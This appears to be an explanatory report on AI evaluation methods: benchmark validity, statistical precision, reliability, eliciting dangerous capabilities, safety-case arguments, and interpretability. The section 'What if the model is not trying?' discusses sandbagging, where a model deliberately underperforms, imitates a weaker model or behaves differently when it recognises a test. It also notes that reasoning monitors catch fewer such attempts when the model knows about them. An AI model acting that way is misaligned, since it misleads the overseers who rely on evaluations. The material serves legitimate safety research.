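Testers can detect tuning by testing models on questions that developers don't use. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Text Only (Preview)* describes a private set of questions for checking periodically whether models have overfitted to the public ones. If the two sets are equally hard, a much higher public score suggests either tuning or contamination. But once developers learn their scores on the private set and use them to choose models, they are tuning to that set too. The test's makers then have to write new questions, and scores on the new set may not be comparable with the old ones.

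### Do benchmarks measure what their names promise?

People will overstate what an AI can do, even from a private, correctly graded test, if they read more into the score than the questions cover. Bean and colleagues examined this problem of construct validity in 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing to 2,189. A language model reduced these to 522, and 29 experts chose the final 445 and answered 21 questions about each. A second expert reviewed 46 of the papers. Agreement was moderate, at 0.52 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

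About 78% of the papers defined the ability their benchmark was meant to measure, but experts considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, so only about 41% of all the papers had a widely accepted definition. Just over half (53.4%) gave evidence that their benchmark measured that ability, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

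One way to check a benchmark is to compare it with others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses two criteria from psychology. Under convergent validity, models that do well on one mathematics benchmark should also do well on others. Under discriminant validity, their mathematics scores should be less closely related to their scores for different abilities. The second criterion matters because newer models tend to improve at almost everything, so scores on two benchmarks can be correlated even if the benchmarks measure different abilities. Of the papers in the review, 35.2% compared their benchmark with others that measured something similar.

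Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. A benchmark's makers should precisely define the ability they want to measure, keep unrelated difficulties such as strict answer formats from affecting the score, and choose questions that represent the whole task. If they reuse older questions, they should explain the limitations. They should also check for contamination, report statistical uncertainty, analyse the models' mistakes, and justify their claim that the benchmark measures the ability.

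The review applies this advice to GSM8K and concludes that the benchmark is generally valid for grade-school mathematics, though contamination has probably raised scores over time. A high score would not be enough to show general "logical reasoning", partly because the problems also require reading comprehension. Measuring these skills separately would make the result easier to interpret.

The recommendations are sensible, but Bean and colleagues did not test whether benchmarks that follow them predict performance better. The review also left out benchmarks that companies had released without peer review, including some of the most influential ones. Many of the faults in SWE-bench Verified were in individual tests, and the three experts who reviewed each problem had missed them.

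### How precise is a score?

A benchmark contains only some of the questions that its makers could have asked, so a different selection would have produced a somewhat different score. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, and the questions are a random sample, the standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A score of 80% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times as large, or about 3.5 points, so a reasonable range for the model's true accuracy is 76.5% to 83.5%.

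Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions, which is difficult when only a few experts can write them. When Epoch AI released the corrected FrontierMath, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on its hardest tier. The private part of that tier has 41 problems, so the margin of error is roughly 10 points.

The margin of error does not account for contamination, wrong answer keys or badly chosen questions. The formula also assumes random sampling, but only 17.1% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used it even in part. A narrow margin can therefore make a misleading score look more trustworthy than it is.

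Two models usually answer the same questions, and a paired comparison takes advantage of this. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which is better. Let $a$ be the number that only model A answers correctly and $b$ the number that only model B does. B's lead is $(b-a)/n$, with a standard error of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{a+b-\frac{(b-a)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose model A scores 80% and model B scores 83% on 500 questions. If they answered separate sets of questions, the margin of error on the difference would be 4.8 points, and B's three-point lead could easily be luck. If they answered the same questions, and B alone was right on 25 and A alone on 10, the margin would be only 2.3 points, so B would probably be better at questions of this kind. If those counts were 60 and 45 instead, the lead would still be three points, but the margin would be 4.0 points and the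 result inconclusive.

Paired comparison needs no extra testing, only the results for each question. Scale AI uses a simpler rule for its leaderboard and counts one model as better than another only if their 95% ranges do not overlap. In this example, B would need a lead of almost seven points. The rule prevents people from making too much of small differences, but it also hides some real ones.

### One success or a reliable skill?

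If a model has a 95% chance of success on each task, and its mistakes are independent, it will complete ten tasks in a row only about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$). Yet even a poor model will probably succeed at least once in ten attempts:

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | almost 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 80% | almost 100% | 11% |
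| 95% | almost 100% | 60% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 90% |

A company that shows only the best of ten attempts can make a model that usually fails look competent. The rare success shows that the model can do the task, but not how likely it is to succeed on a customer's next attempt.

Average accuracy alone doesn't show how reliable a model is. A model that averages 95% may have a small chance of error on every question, or it may always answer 95% of the questions correctly and always fail the rest. Testers have to ask the same questions repeatedly to tell the difference.

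Google DeepMind released a benchmark for this purpose, Humanity's First Exam, on 24 November 2026. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes 544 elementary text and image prompts that cover 20 basic abilities. In one, the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The exam measures whether a model answers such questions, and slight variations of them, correctly every time.

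*An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with every answer correct on 92.4% of the groups of easy questions. When one correct answer was enough, the top twelve models all scored between 99.3% and 100%. The best models can therefore do nearly all of these tasks, but do not do all of them consistently. Even the top model may make very few mistakes. If each group involved ten attempts, for instance, a model that was right 99.2% of the time would score 92.4%.

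LSDI's *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) cautions that this is not an independent evaluation, since Google DeepMind also makes models, though a rival's model leads the ranking. Future versions of the exam may have a bigger problem, because Google invited the public to submit everyday questions that current models get wrong. If it adds many of these, scores will understate how reliable models are on ordinary questions, as they do on the adversarial test sets that Bowman criticized.

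Consistency is lower on harder work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. Astra might have a 91% chance of success on each attempt at every question, in which case a user could remove most errors by running each task several times and taking the most common answer. Or it might always get the same 62.5% of questions right and make the same mistakes on the others, in which case repetition would not help. The results for each question would show which is closer to the truth.

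Showing that a model is highly reliable takes many trials. If it makes no mistakes in $n$ independent attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. A tester would need about 300 flawless attempts to support a claim of 99% reliability, and about 3,000 for 99.9%. Running that many trials is practical for a short question, but much less so for a programming task that runs for hours and needs an expert to check the result.

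## Can testing show that a system lacks an ability?

A model that fails every attempt at a task may be unable to do it, or the testers may not have found the set-up in which it succeeds. The difference matters most for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, because AI companies often justify releasing a model by reporting that it did poorly on tests of them.

### A floor without a ceiling

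Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound. A success proves that a model can do a task, but when a model fails, they see no principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out everything it can do.

The CyberSecEval 2 benchmark includes buffer overflows, a common fault in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of these faults. Researchers on another project, Naptime, then gave the same model a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when given several. According to AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, the model still did not have dangerous hacking abilities, but Meta, which ran the original test, was wrong to think that its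 results had ruled them out.

A test score also sets a lower bound on ability only for tasks similar to those in the test. A model that correctly answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on other questions from the same source, but it might do much better or worse against a real network.

Failures cannot prove inability, but they can still be good evidence of it. Suppose that someone initially gives a 50% chance that a model has an ability, and that the testers would find the ability with probability $e$ if the model had it. If the testers find nothing, the chance that the model has the ability falls to

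$$\frac{1-e}{2-e}.$$

This is 33% if $e$ is 0.5, 9% if $e$ is 0.9, and 1% if $e$ is 0.99. Thorough testing can therefore make an ability very unlikely, but nobody knows how large $e$ is for a new frontier model. This is much less of a problem for old models. People have experimented for years with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so it is safe to say that it cannot write a working web browser.

How large $e$ needs to be also depends on who might use the ability. If the worry is misuse by criminals, testers only have to draw out the model's abilities better than the criminals can. A company can give its testers an advantage by letting them fine-tune the model and use a version without safety training, while customers get only monitored access. The advantage largely disappears if the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or someone steals them. If the worry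 is the model acting harmfully on its own, being better than human attackers is not enough, because the model might use abilities that no human knows how to draw out.

### Zero successes in 60 attempts

Statistics can answer a narrower question. A run of failures limits a model's success rate in the same way that a run of flawless attempts limits its failure rate. If a model's true success rate is $p$, the chance that it fails 60 independent attempts is $(1-p)^{60}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives

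$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 4.9\%.$$

A tester can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below about 5%. But this bound applies only to the tasks in the test and the way the tester ran the model. A bound calculated from GPT-4 Turbo's failures with its first scaffold would not have applied to the model with its second scaffold.

The spread of attempts across tasks also matters. Sixty failed attempts at one task provide little evidence about other tasks. One failed attempt at each of 60 tasks puts an upper limit on the average success rate, but the model might still succeed every time on one task in 25, and an attacker may need only one such task.

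Even a 4.9% success rate can be useful to someone who can recognise a success and easily try again. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is over 99%. Anthropic once planned to allow for this in its tests of AI research ability. AI Lab Watch reports that the plan allowed a model ten tries at each task and counted a single success as a pass, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time can probably be improved a lot. This rule makes a false negative less likely, but a model with a 5% success rate would still fail all ten tries about 60% of the time.

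### Predicting rare behaviour from a small test

Companies' models answer billions of requests a day, so a behaviour that occurs once in a million requests would occur thousands of times a day. A tester would need about three million requests without seeing the behaviour to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate is below one in a million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such behaviour from a few hundred or a thousand requests.

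Instead of recording whether a request produced the behaviour, they estimated the probability that it would. They did this either by sending the same request many times or by reading off the probabilities that the model assigned to particular words. A request that fails on the first try may still have a small chance of working, and these small chances follow a pattern. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one request in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for large enough $n$,

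$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are positive constants. They fitted the constants to the ten riskiest requests in a test and then extended the curve to larger numbers of requests.

For example, suppose that the riskiest of 100 requests works once in 10,000 tries, and the riskiest of 1,000 works once in 1,000 tries. With base-10 logarithms, the left side of the formula has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. It should fall by another quarter with each further tenfold increase, to 2.25 at 10,000 requests and 1.69 at 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 requests would then work about 2% of the time.

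In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to predict the risk from the worst of 90,000. Their predictions were within a factor of ten 86% of the time, and 72% of the time across all the test sizes. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some predictions must have been very far off. Predicting too little risk is the more dangerous mistake. About a third of the predictions were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of the riskiest ones.

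They also found that the total risk can be high even if no single request works reliably. If 100,000 requests each have a one-in-10,000 chance of producing harmful instructions, at least one almost certainly will.

This method improves on counting failures, but it has three limits. Jones and colleagues assumed that users would send the same kinds of requests as the testers, whereas real attackers change their approach when something fails. They checked predictions only up to about a thousand times the size of the test. The method also needs measurable traces of the behaviour in a fixed set-up, so it cannot predict what a new tool or scaffold would make possible.

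### How testers draw out an ability

Elicitation starts with making sure that the model runs properly. Epoch AI tested the same models through different companies' servers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that one model, GLM-4.6, scored about 80% on some companies' servers and below 40% on others. Some servers cut answers short, and others rejected requests because too many had arrived at once. Epoch AI counted these errors as wrong answers to show the problem, but it normally removes them before publishing a score. A less careful tester could mistake such errors for a lack of scientific knowledge.

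The next and easiest step is to try different prompts. For short questions, the choice of prompt matters less than it used to. When Epoch AI changed the prompt and the amount of randomness for one of OpenAI's models, the model's average score on GPQA-Diamond ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could easily be chance on a test of this size. Prompts can matter much more in long tasks, where they also include instructions on how to use tools and what to do when something goes wrong.

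Testers then add tools, such as a code interpreter or a web browser, and a scaffold to manage them. Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15, far more than the benchmark's margin of error. Scaffolds generally make the most difference to weaker models, so a poor one can exaggerate how far behind they are. When Epoch AI later upgraded its version of the benchmark, including the scaffold, and retested key models, their scores rose significantly. Comparing a new model's score with an older model's score from before the upgrade would therefore overstate the progress between them.

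More computing time can help too, because the model can reason for longer, check its work or make several attempts. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, based on single attempts. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72, AI Lab Watch reports. The higher figure is the better guide only if the user can easily pick out the best attempt.

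The testers' skill and effort also affect the result. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported scores of 0.21 for Claude 3.6 Sonnet and 0.24 for its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR had already got 0.51 from the older model on the same tasks. Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's but, according to AI Lab Watch, did not explain why. If most of the difference came from how well the testers drew out the model's abilities, their methods affected the score far more than the change of model did.

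Testing has no obvious stopping point. A tester can reasonably become more confident that a system lacks an ability when several quite different methods no longer improve its score, but the GPT-4 Turbo result shows that one new scaffold can still reverse the conclusion.

### Which ARC-AGI-3 score is the right one?

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with the one that keeps its earlier reasoning. Both scores were public on the same day, 3 September 2026 (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*).

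The difference did not come from more reasoning. The Next Web reports that Astra still scored 96.7% with the harness that keeps its reasoning when its reasoning effort was set to none. That was 34 points more than it scored with the standard harness at maximum effort. On the 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.66 times faster with the harness that keeps its reasoning. With the standard harness, it probably had to rediscover what it had already worked out.

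The 62.7% score is better for comparing Astra with other models, because they can all use the standard harness. If every company used its own harness for comparisons, each would be tempted to tune it to the benchmark. The 99.9% score is better evidence of what Astra can do. For programming tests, Epoch AI similarly recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best systems can do.

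Even a standard harness suits some models better than others. It may discard information that one model relies on and another hardly needs, so a different harness could change the ranking. A business that wants to use Astra should test it with the software it plans to use, since Astra's performance there may not match either score.

### Fine-tuning as a check on failure

Fine-tuning means training a model further, often on examples of a task done well. It is usually the strongest check on a negative result, because it changes the model itself and does not depend on finding the right prompt. A model that succeeds after training on a few examples almost certainly had most of the ability already, since a few examples are not enough to teach it mathematics or programming. The claim that a model lacks the ability is much more believable if it still fails after training on many good examples.

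Researchers can test how well this works on models whose hidden abilities they know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) created models that showed their full ability only if the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without the password. In effect, they measured $e$, the chance that a method finds an ability the model has, though only for small models and artificially hidden abilities.

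The tasks were programming, mathematics, explaining mistakes in code and answering multiple-choice questions. On tasks that required long answers, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, possibly because each one contains much less information. Training on one subject usually recovered performance on others too. For example, training on programming could recover performance in mathematics, and vice versa.

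Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training rewards the good ones. Testers can use this method when they have no good examples but can recognise a correct answer. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining mistakes, but it worked poorly in mathematics when the locked model almost never gave a correct answer that training could reward.

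Fine-tuning on examples can also fail to reveal an ability. When Greenblatt and colleagues used examples from a weaker model, many of them wrong, the locked models did better than the weaker model but often stayed far below their hidden ability, however many examples they saw. Anthropic had fine-tuned Claude 3 on examples from an earlier Claude in some of its tests for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt and colleagues thought this weakened any conclusions from those tests.

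The problem is worse for superhuman abilities. Barnett and Thiergart point out that if a model could find a kind of security fault that no human has thought of, testers would have no examples to train it on. Testers might still use reinforcement learning, but only if they could recognise a success and the model sometimes produced one.

Abilities that a model hides for other reasons may also be harder to recover than password-locked ones. In a simplified experiment, small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to recover the ability as models locked later. High recovery rates in password-locking experiments are encouraging, but testers can't assume the same rate for a frontier model.

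Fine-tuning does not replace the other methods, because it does not show what tools or a scaffold would add. A long training run may also teach the model a new ability, in which case success shows only what the model can be trained to do. That still matters if the model's weights are public, because anyone with enough skill and money can train it the same way.

### What if the model is not trying?

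Prompts, tools and scaffolds work best if the model is trying to do well. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) examines what testers can conclude without assuming that it is. He describes both the tester and the model by the differences each can detect.

In his example, there are 20 worked solutions to a problem. Each has a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed. The tester looks only at the final answer. A model that can also judge the reasoning can ignore the reasoning and reply exactly like a model that can't judge it, so the tester cannot tell the two apart. But a model that mistakes every 8 for a 3 has to give the same reply to both digits, so it must get one wrong if they need different replies.

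A strong model can imitate a weak one, so failing a test shows that a model lacks an ability only if it was trying to pass. If it answers exactly as a weaker model would, no test of its answers can reveal the difference, however difficult the questions are. Passing shows that the model can detect at least the differences the test requires, because a weak model cannot reliably imitate a strong one on a test that covers the differences it misses. A second tester who reads the reasoning would let a willing model demonstrate that it can judge that reasoning, but would not force an unwilling model to do so.

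Mahran concludes that a model's behaviour alone can show that it lacks an ability only if we assume that the model cooperated. This follows from his definitions, but it does not show how likely a model is to imitate a weaker one. The model would have to know how the weaker one would answer every question, including which mistakes it would make, and be able to reproduce those answers. Mahran also assumes that a model either detects a difference or does not, and always gives the same reply to the same input, while real models are less consistent. In practice, testers need evidence that does not depend on the model's choice of answers. They can fine-tune the model or study its internal activity, which may contain knowledge missing from its answers.

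Deliberate underperformance on a test is called sandbagging. Experiments that Mahran reviews show that language models can do this, but researchers mostly induced it, so the results do not show how often models do it on their own. Some checks have detected sandbagging. Adding random noise to a model's weights normally lowers its score, but in several experiments it raised the scores of models that were sandbagging. Software that monitored the models' written reasoning caught most attempts, though fewer when the models knew about the monitor. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model might recognise a test and behave differently elsewhere, so good behaviour in a test is limited evidence of how it will behave in use.

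### Deciding without proof

Companies have to decide whether to release a model even though they can't prove that it lacks a dangerous ability. One option is to act as if it has the ability until there is good evidence that it doesn't. OpenAI's safety rules include two levels of dangerous ability, "High" and "Critical", with stricter safeguards for Critical. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, from February 2026, OpenAI treated that model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, it named Astra as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity.

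A precautionary rating protects against underestimating a model, but people can easily misread it. "Cannot rule out" describes the company's uncertainty. Someone who reported in early August that Astra had reached the Critical level would have overclaimed, even though OpenAI later decided it had.

Developers can also ask people who know the model well. After Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of the tests that Anthropic used to rule out one level of research ability, Anthropic asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at the company. They said it could not. Their experience covered far more varied work than a benchmark does, but they worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

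AI Lab Watch complains that companies often do not explain why their test results show that a model is safe. It examined reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on models from 2025. OpenAI's o3, for example, did well on one of four biology tests and matched or substantially beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, but did not explain why o3 was below that level or what result would have put it above. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human performance. Anthropic published thresholds for many of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4 but mostly did not explain what they meant.

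This complaint would stand even if the companies had elicited their models' abilities perfectly, because a score shows that a model is safe only if there is reason to think a dangerous model would have scored higher. There is less support for AI Lab Watch's further claim that reported abilities are substantially weaker than true ones. AI Lab Watch chose its examples because they were bad, and says outsiders don't have enough information for a systematic analysis. The companies may also have had good reasons they did not publish.

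*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require companies to publish and defend the assumptions behind their safety claims. For an existing model, a company would have to argue that it has considered all the relevant ways the model could cause harm, that a model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the harmful ones, and that its testers have adequately drawn out the model's abilities. The third claim includes Mahran's assumption that the model cooperates. Independent experts would review the arguments, and development would stop if the arguments were inadequate.

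Many companies also rely on a safety margin: they test for an easier ability that should appear before the dangerous one, and strengthen their safeguards when a model acquires it. Barnett and Thiergart object that the gap between the two may be smaller than expected, or that both abilities may appear together, for instance because someone discovers a better scaffold. A margin based on the scaffold effects that Epoch AI measured, 11 to 15 points, would cover many ordinary failures of elicitation, but not GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71%. Margins are worth having, but a company needs to state how large an error its margin allows for, so that others can judge whether it is enough.

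How strictly regulators should apply the proposal is much harder to settle. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can currently justify assuming full elicitation for a model that might act harmfully on its own. Requiring that justification for every frontier model would in effect stop frontier development. People who think catastrophe is likely may welcome that, while others will object to a standard that no amount of testing can meet. A milder rule would only require companies to publish their results, explain how they interpret them and state what would change their minds. AI Lab Watch thinks this should be easy, and that better elicitation and real accountability would take more effort.

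## What can a model's internals reveal that its answers do not?

A model that deliberately fails a test can hide an ability from anyone who sees only its answers. Even when a model doesn't fail on purpose, it may contain information that its answer leaves out, or get a question right by a method that will fail on other questions. Researchers with access to a model's weights can look for these problems by studying the calculations between the question and the answer.

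A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer updates the list, partly by drawing on the lists for earlier tokens. Researchers call these numbers activations, and a single unit inside a layer a neuron. Activations are easy to record but hard to interpret. Researchers mostly interpret them by training a probe to read information from them, or by changing them to see what happens to the output.

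### Training a probe

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal activity. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model distinguishes nouns from verbs. They run sentences through it, record the activations for each word at one layer, and label each word with its part of speech. They train the probe on most of these examples, leaving the model itself unchanged, and check its accuracy on the rest. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

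$$p = \text{softmax}(Wh + b),$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $W$ and $b$ are numbers learned in training, and softmax turns the resulting scores into a probability for each label. Researchers also use small neural networks as probes, which can pick up more complicated patterns.

A flexible probe can be accurate because it has learned the task on its own. If the activations identify the word "table", the probe can memorise that "table" is usually a noun, even if the model doesn't represent parts of speech. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels from the real task and kept that label wherever the word appeared. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as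 its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

They tested several probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three were about equally accurate on the real task, but the large network could learn almost any labelling, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may have done better on the first layer only because that layer makes individual words easier to identify.

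*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activity encodes the property. That is reasonable if memorising words is the only shortcut. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it only one label, so the best strategy there is pure memorisation.

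Researchers can instead design a control for the particular shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would lead to success when copied into another run. Early states worked more often than late ones, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting how early a state was. To check for this, the paper also trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat these controls, by an average of 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

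### Changing the activity

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is present, and the model may never use it. To test whether it does, researchers change part of the model's internal activity while it runs. They can remove that activity by setting it to zero or to its average value (ablation), replace it with activity from the same place when the model was processing a different question (patching), or adjust it until a probe gives a different reading.

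An intervention that only makes the model worse is weak evidence, because damaging almost any important part would do that. The evidence is much stronger if researchers predict a specific new answer and the model then gives it. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because another part of the model may be doing the same job.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model trained only to continue sequences learns anything about the process that produced them or, as some critics argued, just a long list of surface patterns. They trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. In Othello, players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any opposing discs trapped between their own. The model received each move as one of 60 tokens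 and received no information about the rules or the board.

After training, the move the model ranked as most likely was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The model had not simply memorised games. When Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02%.

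They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, only a little better than on an untrained network. A probe with a hidden layer was wrong 1.7% of the time, or about one square per board, compared with 26.2% on the untrained network.

To see whether the model used this board, Li and colleagues picked a square and adjusted the activations until the probe's output for it changed, for instance from white to black. They had to repeat the change in several layers, because later layers partly undid it. They then checked the model's predicted moves against the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors, while the model's original predictions would have averaged 2.68. On another 1,000 positions that can never occur in a legal game, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The model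 could not have seen these impossible positions in training, so this is strong evidence that it was working out moves from an internal board.

The experiment also shows that researchers can underestimate a model by using the wrong probe, just as they can by using the wrong prompt. Because their linear probes failed, Li and colleagues concluded that the board representation was nonlinear "in an essential way". A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reported a linear one. Linear probes worked when the labels depended on whose turn it was, instead of always being black and white.

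The finding has since held up in larger models. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

### Planning a rhyme

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, which like other language models writes one token at a time, plans further ahead. They built a simplified copy of the model and broke its activity down into features, each of which tends to respond to something recognisable, such as a word or an idea.

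In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it wrote the first word of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active, and the line it wrote ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line in "habit" instead, and when they added a feature for "green", it ended the line in "green". The words in the middle of the line also changed to lead naturally to the new ending. The model had therefore chosen a rhyme in advance and written towards it. But a couplet requires planning only one line ahead, so this isn't evidence that the model could plan a novel or a week's work.

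### Answers that a model recognises but does not give

Models may also encode facts that they fail to state. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such facts in three models with seven to nine billion parameters: Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2. They asked each model roughly 1,700 questions about people's spouses, products' makers, books' authors and musicians' record labels. For each question, they collected 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct answer if it was missing.

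They measured knowledge by how well a scoring method separated correct answers from incorrect ones:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer}}.$$

Three of the four scoring methods used only the model's output probabilities. Two were based on how likely the model was to write the answer, and one on how likely it was to reply "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The fourth was a linear probe, trained on other questions, that used the model's activations after it had processed the question and a proposed answer.

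The probe gave the highest value of $K$ for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its $K$ was on average 40% higher than that of the best other method, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 76% and never wrote "Volvo Buses". When asked to judge the answers, it was equally confident that "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" were correct. The probe, however, ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second.

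This kind of knowledge is of limited use if nobody can extract it. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% when they added correct answers that were missing from the 1,000, but an ordinary user would need to know those answers already to add them. The models' internals could therefore be used to identify some correct answers that the models had not generated. That would still be useful in a system that gets possible answers from elsewhere, such as a search engine, and uses the model to choose between them.

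The size of the gap also depends on how well the output-based methods draw out what the models know. Asking a model whether an answer was true worked better than the other two methods in every case, and a better way of asking might have narrowed the gap further. The study used only one wording of each question and no model larger than nine billion parameters, so its 40% figure may not apply to frontier models.

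### Correct answers from unexpected methods

Internal evidence can also show that a correct answer means less than it seems to. A person who correctly adds dozens of three-digit numbers has probably learned a procedure that also works for longer ones. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined whether the same was true of four language models, mainly the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.

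The researchers first identified the parts of the model that mattered for arithmetic. While the model processed "226 − 68 =", they replaced one part's activity with its activity for another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If the part was important, the model became less likely to answer 158 and more likely to answer 38. These important parts accounted for 96% of the model's performance when the activity of everything else was set to its average. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for each arithmetic operation.

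Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to simple rules. One neuron was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it made all the answers in that range slightly more likely. Others responded when, for example, the first number was even. No single rule was enough to find the answer, but many together could make 158 more likely than any other number. The researchers called this combination of rules a "bag of heuristics".

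Nikankin and colleagues tested this explanation by switching off all the neurons that followed a given rule. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. In another model, Pythia, switching off the 25 most relevant neurons in each layer reduced accuracy to almost zero. The explanation still depends partly on the researchers' choices, because they defined the rules and counted a neuron as following one if the overlap was large enough. The models also process numbers of up to three digits as single tokens, and the researchers caution that a model that processes one digit at a time might work differently.

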